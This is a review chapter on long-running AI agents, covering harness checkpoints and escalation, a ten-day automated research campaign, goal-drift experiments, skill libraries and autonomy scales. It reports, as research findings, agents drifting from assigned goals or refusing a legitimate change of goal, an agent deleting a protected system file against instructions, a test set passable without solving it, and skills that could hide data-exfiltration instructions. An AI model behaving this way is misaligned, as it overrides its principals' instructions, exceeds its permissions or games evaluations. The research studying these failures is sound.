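Nijkamp and colleagues instead organize their files by time scale, in seven levels from a tool call that takes seconds to a goal that takes a week. Each level keeps a short file that summarizes the file below it. The driver reads at most 40 lines of any log and leaves the rest to worker sessions. A poor summary near the bottom could hide a problem from every level above it, so three kinds of message are passed up in full: alarms, requests for help, and verdicts that an experiment should stop.

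### Wake-ups, standing decisions and escalation

Nijkamp and colleagues use a timer to start the next piece of work, since saved files can't start it. Before going to sleep, the driver writes down how long to wait, and the harness wakes it when the time is up. The driver then reads its files, applies any rules it set earlier, decides what to do, acts and updates the files. They call each cycle a tick. A simple program can check beforehand whether anything is due and skip the wake-up if nothing is.

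Standing decisions are the human's earlier answers, stored in a file that the driver reads at every wake-up so that it can continue while the human is away. If the archivist decides on the second day to keep misspelled surnames as written and add the correct spelling in brackets, the agent can apply that answer to hundreds of later cases. A count of interventions would include only one answer, although the archivist effectively decided all those cases. The agent may also apply the answer where it doesn't fit, for example to a councillor who changed the spelling of his name.

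Escalation rules determine which questions reach the human. The harness gives each piece of work to the cheapest model that could plausibly do it, and a more capable model reviews the result. If the work fails the review, the first model gets feedback and tries again. After a second failure, the work goes to a stronger model. The human is the final level of escalation and handles only listed types of decisions.

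Mirsky's level 3 requires an agent to know when to hand back control, and this escalation ladder makes that easier. Software can count two failed reviews or check a decision against a list, so escalation depends less on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty. Escalation still depends on the reviewer, because a bad result that passes review won't be escalated.

The harness also gives a stalled worker new instructions and restarts a dead driver from its checkpoint, but it stops after repeated restarts. Without a stopping rule, an agent could spend days and a lot of money on a problem it can't solve. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) recommends that every unattended job end in a named state, such as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget, and that an error never count as success. Macedo examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable specifications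 for what starts an agent, how it checks its work and when it stops, and found that 74% named their end states.

### Ten days on one research task

Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce report one long run of their design. They asked the agent to reproduce a published result about a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from attempts at tasks made by an earlier version of itself. According to that result, training collapses if the attempts are too old, but a mathematical correction keeps it stable. The agent had to reproduce this with a small model and a large one, using shared computers and a fixed budget, while a person checked in once a day.

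| What they counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Calendar days | 10, with the clock running on 8 |
| Wake-ups of the driver | 211 |
| Context resets | 47 |
| Worker sessions | 403 routine, 35 with a stronger tier of model |
| Experiments | About 40 |
| Independent reviews | 30, with 7 critical findings |
| Escalations | 25 |
| Decisions reserved for the human | 9 |
| Computing time on graphics processors | 2,215 hours of a permitted 3,000 |

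The driver woke about once every 55 minutes on the days when the clock was running, and its context was reset after every four or five wake-ups on average. There were 25 escalations in ten days, or two or three for each daily visit, so the person had a modest but regular part in the work.

The agent reproduced the result. At both model sizes, training without the correction collapsed once the attempts were too old, while training with it remained stable. The full method also reached the test environment's maximum score sooner than the comparison version. Nijkamp and colleagues report that the agent kept track of the work through every reset.

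Three episodes show what the mechanisms did. In the first, the large model's training still took 958 seconds per step after three worker sessions, and none had found out why. The driver then wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker new directions every 30 minutes, and the time fell to 180 seconds. In the second, a reviewer that had not seen the earlier conversation found that a set of test tasks could be passed without solving them, and the agent rebuilt the set. In the third, a worker ended its session while the job it was watching was still running, which left expensive hardware idle. The driver added a rule to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. A block on stopping early was then added to the agent's harness, and the problem didn't recur.

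The campaign shows that an agent can keep a demanding project going for ten days with little human attention. Nijkamp and colleagues call it an existence proof rather than a benchmark. A single campaign, reported by the people who designed the system, can't show how often this would work. It is also unclear which mechanisms mattered, because there was no comparison run in an ordinary harness. The agent had a published result to aim for, and without a known answer it would be harder to tell whether the work was on course.

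### Drift from the goal

An agent can resume correctly after every interruption and still pursue the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They tested it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions might tell it to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while emails and news articles suggest that the fund should give more weight to profit. None of the messages contains a direct order to change the goal.

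They scored drift through action by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without such pressure:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e

φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit the goal in the run without pressure, and φ_e is the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the portfolio remains in stocks the agent should have sold.

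In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to the goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents usually drifted more through inaction than through action, often buying the right stocks but failing to sell the wrong ones.

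Agents may drift because they imitate their own earlier behavior. The length of the history doesn't seem to be the main cause, since most drift scores fell substantially when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers call the evidence for imitation suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

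Newer models are much harder to push off course directly. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Many others invested new money correctly but left the old investments in place.

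This matters for an agent that works across sessions, because each session starts from what an earlier one left behind. If a cheap worker model misunderstands the goal and records its work as progress, a better model may continue from that record. A fresh session with the goal in its own file would have fewer examples of bad behavior to imitate than one that continues a long transcript. This is a reasonable argument for short checkpoints, although neither study tested them.

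Sticking to a goal can also be a fault. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions halfway through, as an employer might. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. A long-running agent has to resist pressure from emails it reads but accept a change from the person in charge. An agent could score well on a test of the first ability and still lack the second.

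### Where long tasks break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied the point at which agents fail as tasks get longer. The researchers defined a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Buying headphones online might take eight, and it would still count as an eight-action task if an agent took 50. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

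Success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. On web tasks it collapsed after very few additions, while on operating system and database tasks it held up longer. A robot could reliably move one block but fail completely at a task with three steps in a row. These models are more than a year old, so the points at which they fail have probably changed. The differences between kinds of work fit METR's finding that time horizons vary widely between fields.

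The researchers distinguish two memory problems that look the same from outside. In one, the information has left the context window. In the other, it is still there but the agent doesn't act on it. In an example of the second, an agent was told early on not to change sensitive system files and later deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. A state file solves the first problem. For the second, the harness has to repeat the rule at the right moment or block the action.

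*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* concludes that planning and memory failures dominate in long tasks, but its overall figures support this better for planning than for memory. Lost information, ignored information and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of failures. The other 72.5% came from poor plans, misread instructions, missed changes in the environment and earlier mistakes that the agent built on. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers compared it with a human on only 40 failed runs, where agreement was strong. If the shares are roughly right, better memory would not prevent most failures, and the reviews and stopping rules in the Salesforce campaign may have mattered as much as its checkpoints.

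### Continuing, remembering and starting unprompted

People use "persistent" to describe both an agent that finishes a week-long job and one that remembers a user's preferences from last month. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates these two properties. One attempt at a task can span several sessions, and one session can contain several tasks, so an agent may need to keep information within an attempt, across separate tasks, or both. Starting work without being prompted is a third property.

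| Property | Example at the archive | Typical failure | Use in autonomy scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence within one task | The agent continues the index after Sunday's restart | Information disappears when the harness condenses or reloads it | Mirsky's level 4 comes closest, because it requires continuous operation |
| Persistence across tasks | A month later, the agent applies the archivist's spelling rule to a new set of records | Old information is out of date or gets in the way | Part of level 4 on a scale for personal assistants |
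| Starting unprompted | The agent notices that new minutes have arrived and begins to index them | The agent does work that nobody wanted | Part of level 4 on the same scale, and of level 4 for the data agents of Luo and colleagues |

An agent can have any of these properties without the others. A program that checks a website every night starts without a prompt but may remember nothing. A chatbot may remember that its user is vegetarian but never start a conversation. The Salesforce agent kept one task going for ten days, but a person had assigned the task.

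People still start most published loops. In Macedo's collection, a person starts 78% of the loops, a schedule starts 12%, and an event such as a newly proposed code change starts 10%. Only 32% have memory that lasts between runs. The collection comes from one public catalog, and Macedo classified the loops himself, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general.

An agent can run on a schedule without taking the initiative. If an archivist sets it to run every Monday, the archivist has decided when it works and what it does. An agent that notices a gap in the records and decides to fill it has chosen both the task and the time, which is a much larger step in autonomy.

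One five-level scale classifies personal LLM agents, which are assistants with access to one person's data and devices. At levels 1 to 3, the agent responds to commands, and at level 3 it plans and revises its work until the task is complete. At level 4, it also offers help unasked, based on what it knows about the user's history and current situation. It might suggest music after a stressful day, or detect that the user has fallen in the bathroom and decide whether to call for help. At level 5, it represents the user in complex matters and keeps improving itself.

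Level 4 combines memory with initiative, so the scale has no obvious place for an agent with only one of them. The scale also ranks initiative above endurance. The Salesforce agent worked for ten days on an assigned goal, which fits level 3, while an assistant that suggests a playlist unasked could reach level 4. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the playlist assistant could be at level 1, where an agent may make unprompted suggestions if it waits for the user's approval.

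## Building up skills from one task to the next

An agent can carry facts from one task to the next, as well as procedures, such as the steps for turning a supplier's invoice into a spreadsheet row. These procedures are called skills, and a skill library is a store of them that the agent searches when it starts a new task. Some autonomy scales put an agent that improves itself at the top, while others don't grade learning at all. Whether a scale grades learning matters more if agents can write useful skills without help, and tests of this have given mixed results.

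### How Voyager builds its library

The best-known example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Players collect materials and turn them into tools, which let them collect rarer materials. The game sets no final goal. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 and never retrained the model. Everything Voyager learns is in the programs that GPT-4 writes and the harness stores.

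A new skill takes five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt gives the overall aim, which is to discover as many different things as possible, along with the agent's possessions, surroundings, health and past successes and failures. It also asks for a task that isn't too hard yet. Wang and colleagues call this step the automatic curriculum.
2. The harness finds the five most relevant programs in the library, and GPT-4 writes a new program with those five in its prompt.
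3. The program runs in the game. The game returns messages about what happened, the code interpreter returns any errors, and GPT-4 revises the program.
4. A second GPT-4 call receives the task and the agent's current state and judges whether the agent has succeeded. If not, it suggests what to change.
5. If the agent has succeeded, the harness stores the program. If four rounds of writing haven't been enough, Voyager moves on to another task and may try this one again later.

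The library indexes each program by the meaning of its description. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes the short description, and another model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to do it. The harness converts that advice and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding, then picks the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.

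One example in the paper is a stone shovel, which takes a piece of cobblestone and two sticks. GPT-4's first program tried to make the shovel without enough sticks. The game replied that the agent needed two more sticks, and two more planks to make them. GPT-4's revised program counts the sticks and, if there are too few, counts the planks. If there are too few planks as well, it cuts a log and makes some. Once the second GPT-4 call confirms that the agent has its shovel, the program enters the library.

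If the curriculum later proposes collecting snowballs, which requires a shovel, the search would probably return the shovel program. GPT-4 could call it in the first line of a new program that then digs up snow, without having to work out how to make the sticks and planks again. The snowball program would also enter the library, and a program for building a snow golem, which takes eight snowballs and a pumpkin, could call it. A short new program can therefore set off a long series of actions.

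This only works if the stored programs are sound, which depends largely on the check in step 4. Wang and colleagues report that the check sometimes failed, for example by not recognizing that a piece of spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider. Missing a success wastes some time, but approving a broken program would be worse, because it would enter the library and later programs would call it.

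### What the library added in 2023

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier designs. ReAct is the basic loop of thoughts and actions. Reflexion adds a step in which the model writes down what went wrong so that it can do better on the next attempt. AutoGPT divides a goal into smaller goals and works through them in a similar loop. None was made for Minecraft, so the researchers adapted them and gave them information from the game.

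In 160 prompting iterations (rounds of querying the model), Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other designs. The table shows the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, counting only the successful runs out of three.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
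| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager made a wooden tool about 15 times as fast as AutoGPT, but its skill library doesn't explain the difference, since Voyager was almost as fast without it. The library seems to matter later on. Without it, Voyager's discoveries leveled off and the agent never made a diamond tool, although the full version made one in only one of three runs.

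Other parts of the design had larger measured effects. Replacing the curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items by 93%, because the agent often attempted things it wasn't ready for. Removing the second GPT-4 call, which checks for success, cut the number by 73%. Choosing suitable tasks and checking whether they were finished seem to have mattered at least as much as storing the results.

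Wang and colleagues also checked whether the library helps in a new world, which is a better test of it. They started the agents with no possessions and gave them three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, with a limit of 50 iterations.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct or Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never | 0 of 12 each |
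| AutoGPT | Never | Never | Never | Never | 0 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 | 30 | Never | 30 | 4 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 | 30 | 27 | 26 | 11 of 12 |
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 | 12 of 12 |

The skill library reduced the number of iterations Voyager needed by 22–47%, but it hardly changed which tasks the agent could do. AutoGPT succeeded a third of the time with the library and never without it. These results come from small samples in one game, using a model that is more than three years old, but they are still fairly good evidence that stored skills can transfer to new tasks, and even to a different agent.

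### From programs to instruction files

Most skills in use today are written instructions. An intermediate form is workflow memory, in which an agent records the steps that worked in earlier tasks as a general routine. The most common format now is Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025. Other companies' coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, can also load skills in this format.

An Agent Skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. A veterinary clinic might have a skill named "dental-bookings", described as "Use when an owner asks for a dental appointment." The instructions might be to ask for the species, reserve 40 minutes for a rabbit and 60 for a dog, and avoid Friday afternoons.

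According to *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent first sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If one looks useful, the agent loads its full instructions and opens its other files as needed. This saves space in the context window, but the agent may never use a skill with a poor description.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million skills in public repositories, marketplaces and partner collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026. The count excludes duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is lower. The typical instruction file is short, at about 1,200 tokens.

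*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) is an attempt to build a large skill library with some quality control. It collected 216,938 skills. About 102,000 came from public repositories and a marketplace, and a language model wrote the other 115,000 or so from scientific papers, software documentation, web pages and forum posts. Software then checked that the improvements made to each skill matched an exact quotation from the source, which shows where a claim came from but doesn't establish that it's true. Another model gave each of these skills a quality score from 1 to 5, but about 82% received a 4, so the score is of little use for choosing between them.

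Unlike Voyager's skills, those in SkillCenter were not learned by an agent doing tasks, so an agent that uses SkillCenter has a library it did not build.

Sha and colleagues also tested whether the skills help. On ordinary programming and data tasks, four language models did no better with three skills found by keyword search than with three irrelevant texts of the same length. One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 87% with no added text, 83% with the skills and 84% with the irrelevant texts. The models could already do most of these tasks, so the extra text was mainly a distraction.

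By contrast, skills helped a lot when they supplied information the models lacked. The researchers invented rules that nobody could guess, such as an unusual way to calculate a checksum, and wrote each one into a skill. The models solved none of the tasks without the skill and 72–100% with it. In a smaller test with 18 real skills from the library, success rose from 0% to between 61% and 78%, but the researchers had given the models those skills directly. When the models had to rely on the library's own search, they still scored 0%, because the search matched only titles and subject areas and returned the wrong skills.

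Agents that choose their own skills also have trouble finding the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that had to find useful skills in a collection of 34,000, and the benefit of the skills shrank substantially as conditions became more realistic. A skill library can therefore grow without making its agent more capable.

It is less clear what a good skill adds once the agent has found it. Sha and colleagues' results suggest that it supplies missing knowledge. But *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared successful and failed runs and found that skills helped by giving the agent a stable procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases, and by supplying explicit knowledge in only 4.5%. Skills also beat workflow memories by about six percentage points. The two papers' findings are compatible, because Sha and colleagues' models had a single attempt at answering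 and so had little use for a procedure, whereas an agent that takes many steps has many chances to go off course.

### Skills written by agents and by people

SkillsBench compares skills written by people with skills written by agents. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and software scores every result. The people wrote their skills independently of the benchmark, and the researchers rejected any that gave away an answer. The human-written skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

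For three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills. In the first session, it read the task and wrote a skill for it, under instructions not to solve the task. In a second session, it attempted the task with only that skill. The first three rows of the table show the results. The last row comes from Tao and colleagues, who repeated the comparison with a newer model on 83 of the tasks and also tested skills that the agent had revised after seeing how well they worked.

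| Model and harness | No skills | Agent's skills, written in advance | Agent's skills, revised after tests | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | Not tested | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | Not tested | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | Not tested | 60.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 45.5% | 42.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

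Skills that agents wrote in advance made the results worse every time, but the size of the effect is uncertain. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, the average loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench.

SkillsBench examined a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of the 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill it had been given. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time the agent needed for the task. In another case, a skill stated as a "critical gotcha" that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimeters. The agent followed it without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. SkillsBench later changed its scoring to accept the millimeter interpretation as well, which weakens this example. The clearest success was also suspect, because the skill listed what the scoring software would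 check.

Unlike Voyager, the agents in this test wrote their instructions before doing the work, and they had no chance to try a skill and correct it. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that they wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately, so the test doesn't cover a library that has to serve unknown future tasks.

Tao and colleagues had their agent revise its own skills. It starts with a nearly empty skill, attempts the task and reads the record of the attempt to find out what went wrong. It then writes one or two new versions, tests them and submits them to a reviewer, a separate model session that can't see the agent's reasoning. The agent can write up to four versions of each skill. The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, which the agent had already improved on a different set of tasks. The success rate was 60.7% with that earlier improvement and 55.9%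 without it.

Agents can now write skills that beat human-written ones on average, but the comparison somewhat favors the agents. They wrote a skill for each benchmark task and revised it against automatic scores, while the people had written theirs without the benchmark in mind. The agents' skills did much better than the human-written ones in mathematics (92% against 40%) and software engineering (66% against 47%), but worse in cybersecurity (51% against 69%), natural science and finance.

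Testing seems to separate useful skills from useless ones. Voyager made less than half as many discoveries without its check for success, and Tao and colleagues' method needs software that can score each attempt. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit from untested skills across 56 tasks and nine model configurations. Self-improvement is therefore much easier in fields with quick, reliable checks, and people are still involved because somebody has to write those checks.

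### How skills do harm

A bad skill can do more damage than a single mistake because the agent may reuse it on every similar task. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected examples by running the same task with different skills, or with none, while keeping the model, harness and scoring the same. If the agent failed with one skill but succeeded without it or with another, they examined the records to see whether the skill was responsible.

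They found 125 failures of this kind. In 86, a skill that seemed to fit the task led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. In another 24, the agent put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 the skill didn't suit the software environment. Few of the failures came from obviously irrelevant skills. A skill about filing tax returns, for example, can get through because it looks relevant to anyone filing a return, including people in a country with different rules.

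Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but wasted effort. They counted a case only if both tokens and time increased and at least one more than doubled. The main cause, in 114 cases, was unnecessary procedure. In 67 of those, the skill made the agent check its work far more than the task required. For example, a checklist that suits a bank's payment system might waste money on a hobby website.

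These numbers show how skills fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers went looking for failures. Comparing one run with another can also make bad luck look like a bad skill, although reading the records should have caught many such cases. As a rough guide to frequency, SkillsBench found that human-written skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of its 87 tasks, mostly by a few points. Success rates rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills but by only 10.1 on tasks with four or more, and very long instructions brought almost no benefit.

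Skills can also go out of date. The clinic's instruction to reserve 40 minutes for a rabbit becomes wrong when the clinic buys faster equipment, but the agent keeps following it because the file hasn't changed. There is little direct evidence on how much harm stale skills do. The 13 failures from unsuitable software environments are probably the closest, because a skill written for an old version of a program would fail in much the same way. Sha and colleagues plan to flag skills whose sources have changed, but SkillCenter didn't do this at release.

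SkillCenter didn't screen for malicious instructions either. Sha and colleagues note that a skill could be clear and practical, get a top quality score and still contain instructions to send private data to a stranger. Tao and colleagues recommend that people review skills before agents use them, because an agent may load a skill and run its scripts without asking the user.

### Does learning belong in an autonomy scale?

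Li, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Personal LLM Agents*, treat learning as part of autonomy. On their five-level scale, an assistant at the top level represents its user and keeps improving itself. They took the idea of five levels from self-driving cars, but none of SAE's levels requires a car to learn.

The argument for including learning in the definition of autonomy is that a saved skill can replace asking a person for help. Suppose the veterinary clinic's agent has no instructions for rabbits. When an owner first requests a dental check for a rabbit, the agent asks the receptionist how long to reserve and saves the answer as a skill. Over the next three months, it books 50 more of these checks without asking. An agent that couldn't learn would have asked 51 times. By any measure based on human involvement, the agent that learns has become more autonomous.

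Learning skills also requires deciding which ones are worth having, whether a new one works and whether to keep it. Voyager makes all three decisions itself. When people write the skills, they make these decisions before the agent starts, so a count of interventions during the task doesn't include that work. If an office manager spends a weekend writing 20 skill files and the agent then runs all week without asking a question, the count makes the agent look more independent than it was.

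The argument against is that an agent can learn a great deal while people control everything it does. Suppose a second clinic uses the same agent, but its harness holds each booking until the receptionist approves it. The agent builds the same skills and stops asking about rabbits, but the receptionist still approves all 51 bookings. Voyager can also work under close supervision. It couldn't see the game, so Wang and colleagues had people replace the success check by commenting on its buildings, or replace the curriculum by dividing a project into smaller steps. Voyager still wrote the programs, and with this help it built a house and other structures.

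The survey of chemistry agents by Li and colleagues describes planning, memory and reinforcement learning as "enabling mechanisms" that don't define a level. One of the systems it covers, ChemAgent, updates its own memory as it solves chemistry problems. The survey still places it at level 1, the lowest, because what it learns only improves its reasoning within set problems.

At level 4 of the same scale, however, an agent must use what it has learned from completed projects to choose new scientific questions. No system in the survey has reached that level. Li and colleagues avoid a contradiction by counting learning toward level 4 only if it changes the research agenda, not if the agent just reuses a successful procedure. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the top level a test of judgment as well as independence. An agent that chose its research questions at random would need people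 just as little, but it couldn't reach level 4.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) objects more generally to adding up an agent's components, because a system can have memory, tools, skills and plans and still be unable to tell whether a situation calls for action at all. A veterinary clinic's agent might have an excellent skill for rescheduling appointments but use it needlessly when the vet is only ten minutes late. The argument is theoretical and has no experiments behind it, but it fits the evidence that agents often fail to use the skills they have or follow ones that don't suit the task.

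AutoGPT's results with Voyager's skill library are perhaps the best reason not to make learning a separate autonomy level. AutoGPT went from 0 to 4 successes in 12 attempts after the researchers gave it the library, which is a set of files. The files made it more capable, although it had learned nothing itself and people supervised it no less than before. A skill that an agent writes for itself also makes it more capable, but whether it then works with less human involvement depends on what people let it do with the skill, as the two clinics show.

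Sha and colleagues treat skills as separate from the stages of autonomy. Their four-stage scale grades only the human role, from people doing all the work to people auditing agents from time to time. Skills become more important at the higher stages, because an agent that works without an expert nearby needs another source of the expert's knowledge.

Control over learning does belong in an autonomy scale. An agent that can add skills to its own library without approval has more autonomy than one that needs approval, even if both end up with the same skills. Reviewing new skills can also be an efficient form of human oversight. If the clinic's agent misheard the receptionist and saved a skill with 14 minutes instead of 40, a vet who checked each new skill would have to catch the error only once, while a receptionist who checked only the bookings would have to catch it 50 times.

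## Assigning a level to a real agent

The two veterinary clinics ran the same agent, but it had more autonomy at the first clinic, where nobody had to approve its bookings. A level therefore applies to an agent as configured, not to the model inside it. Guo and colleagues also treat performance as a property of the model and the harness together. One setting can change the level. For example, the research agent in *Atlas* (2026) has an unattended mode in which every tool runs automatically, including the one that starts experiments.

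An evaluator can find an agent's level by reading its program to see what the program permits, or by running the agent to see how much help it needs. The two methods can give different levels for the same agent.

### Reading the program

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent by reading the software that connects the model to its tools and users, without running the agent. They give it a lower, middle or higher autonomy score on each of five attributes. They tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents that use tools and exchange messages with each other. Three researchers rated the applications and agreed on the scores. The table shows the scoring rules, with the number of applications that received each score in parentheses.

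| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Specific tools that the developer set up (2) | Any code the agent writes (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that protects the host computer (2) | The internet and the host computer (7) | 0.60 |
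| Orchestration | The developer fixes the order of steps (2) | The order can vary, but the number of steps has a limit (5) | No limit (3) | 0.67 |
| Human checkpoints | The agent always consults the user (2) | It consults the user about when to stop (1) | It never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.64 over all the attributes.

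Much of the work is looking up settings. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which match the three steps for human checkpoints. Checking settings is cheap, and it can be done without running an unfamiliar agent that might damage something. Cihon and colleagues hope to use AI to grade all open-source AutoGen applications in the same way.

The raters agreed least about which actions an agent can take. These are hard to determine from its code because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which AutoGen's settings don't cover.

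Human checkpoints were scored inconsistently. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one agent that involves a person and other agents that carry out the work without human involvement. The scoring rules give mixed settings like these a middle score, but GraphRAG received the lowest score and Dream Team the highest.

Even a clear setting can be misleading. An AutoGen agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The user can then veto the action but doesn't have to approve it, which is the difference between levels 6 and 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The setting also doesn't show how much each question matters. Cihon and colleagues ask, without answering, whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after several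 search tools have failed.

The scores for actions and environment measure agency, not the human's role. An application that can run any code but asks the user before every step would score high on actions and low on human checkpoints. Cihon and colleagues don't add the five scores together, so anyone who wants a single level has to decide how to combine them.

### From fixed code to steps the model chooses

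An agent can also get a single grade based on its program's structure. Cihon and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale published in 2023 by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The examples below use a hotel that receives emails from guests.

| Level | Structure | How the hotel's program might work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed code | It sends every guest the same reply |
| 1 | One call to a model | The model writes the reply |
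| 2 | Chain | The model summarizes the email, translates it and writes a reply, always in that order |
| 3 | Router | The model chooses once between replying, giving a refund and forwarding the email |
| 4 | State machine | The model keeps choosing from the developer's list of actions until it has dealt with the email |
| 5 | Autonomous | The model keeps choosing and isn't limited to a list |

A ReAct agent with a fixed set of actions would be at level 4, and one that can run any code it writes would be at level 5. The ladder is easy to apply because a programmer can usually see whether the code or the model chooses the next step. But the level depends only on how much the developer has left to the model, so the level 5 agent would stay at level 5 even if its user, the hotel manager, had to approve every action.

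### Running the agent with help available

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation" in which a standby user, who may be a person or another AI system, can help the agent with a set of tasks. The evaluator first chooses a threshold T, such as an 80% success rate.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
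2. If it doesn't, the user approves or rejects actions, as at level 4, and the agent tries again.
3. The user's involvement increases in each further round, through advice and shared work, until the agent reaches T.
4. The user records every contribution, and the evaluator uses these records to assign one of the five levels.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, which could be expensive. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level that seems most likely, then reduce the help if the agent passes and increase it if the agent fails.

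These invented results show how the test works for one agent:

| Help available | Success rate | Level if this is the first round to reach T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 5 |
| Approvals and rejections | 66% | 4 |
| Advice | 83% | 3 |
| Shared work | 91% | 2 |
| The user leads | 95% | 1 |

At a threshold of 80%, the agent is at level 3. At 50% it would be at level 5, and at 90% it would be at level 2.

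The example also shows a tension in the proposal by Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design decision but measure it by how much help the agent needs. If a developer put a better model into the same harness and it succeeded on 85% of the tasks alone, the agent would move from level 3 to level 5 at the 80% threshold, even though nobody had changed how it was supposed to involve its user.

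The harness's design can also affect the result. If the harness blocks every action until a person approves it, the agent can't do anything in the first round, however good its model is. The final level therefore doesn't show whether an agent failed a round because it wasn't capable enough or because it wasn't allowed to continue.

Reporting two levels would be more informative, one for the least human involvement the harness permits and one for the least help the agent needs to pass. An agent that is allowed to run alone but needs advice to reach the threshold has more freedom than it can use well. ExxonMobil makes the same distinction by grading capability and permission separately, as Zheng and colleagues describe.

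The helper's skill also affects the level. Approvals improve the results only if the helper recognizes bad actions, and a helper who approved everything would leave the success rate at 58%. The tasks matter too, because a person can't add much if the instructions already contain everything the agent needs. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, excludes any scenario that an agent could complete in the same way without a person. That makes it a better test of cooperation, but it can't identify agents that need no help.

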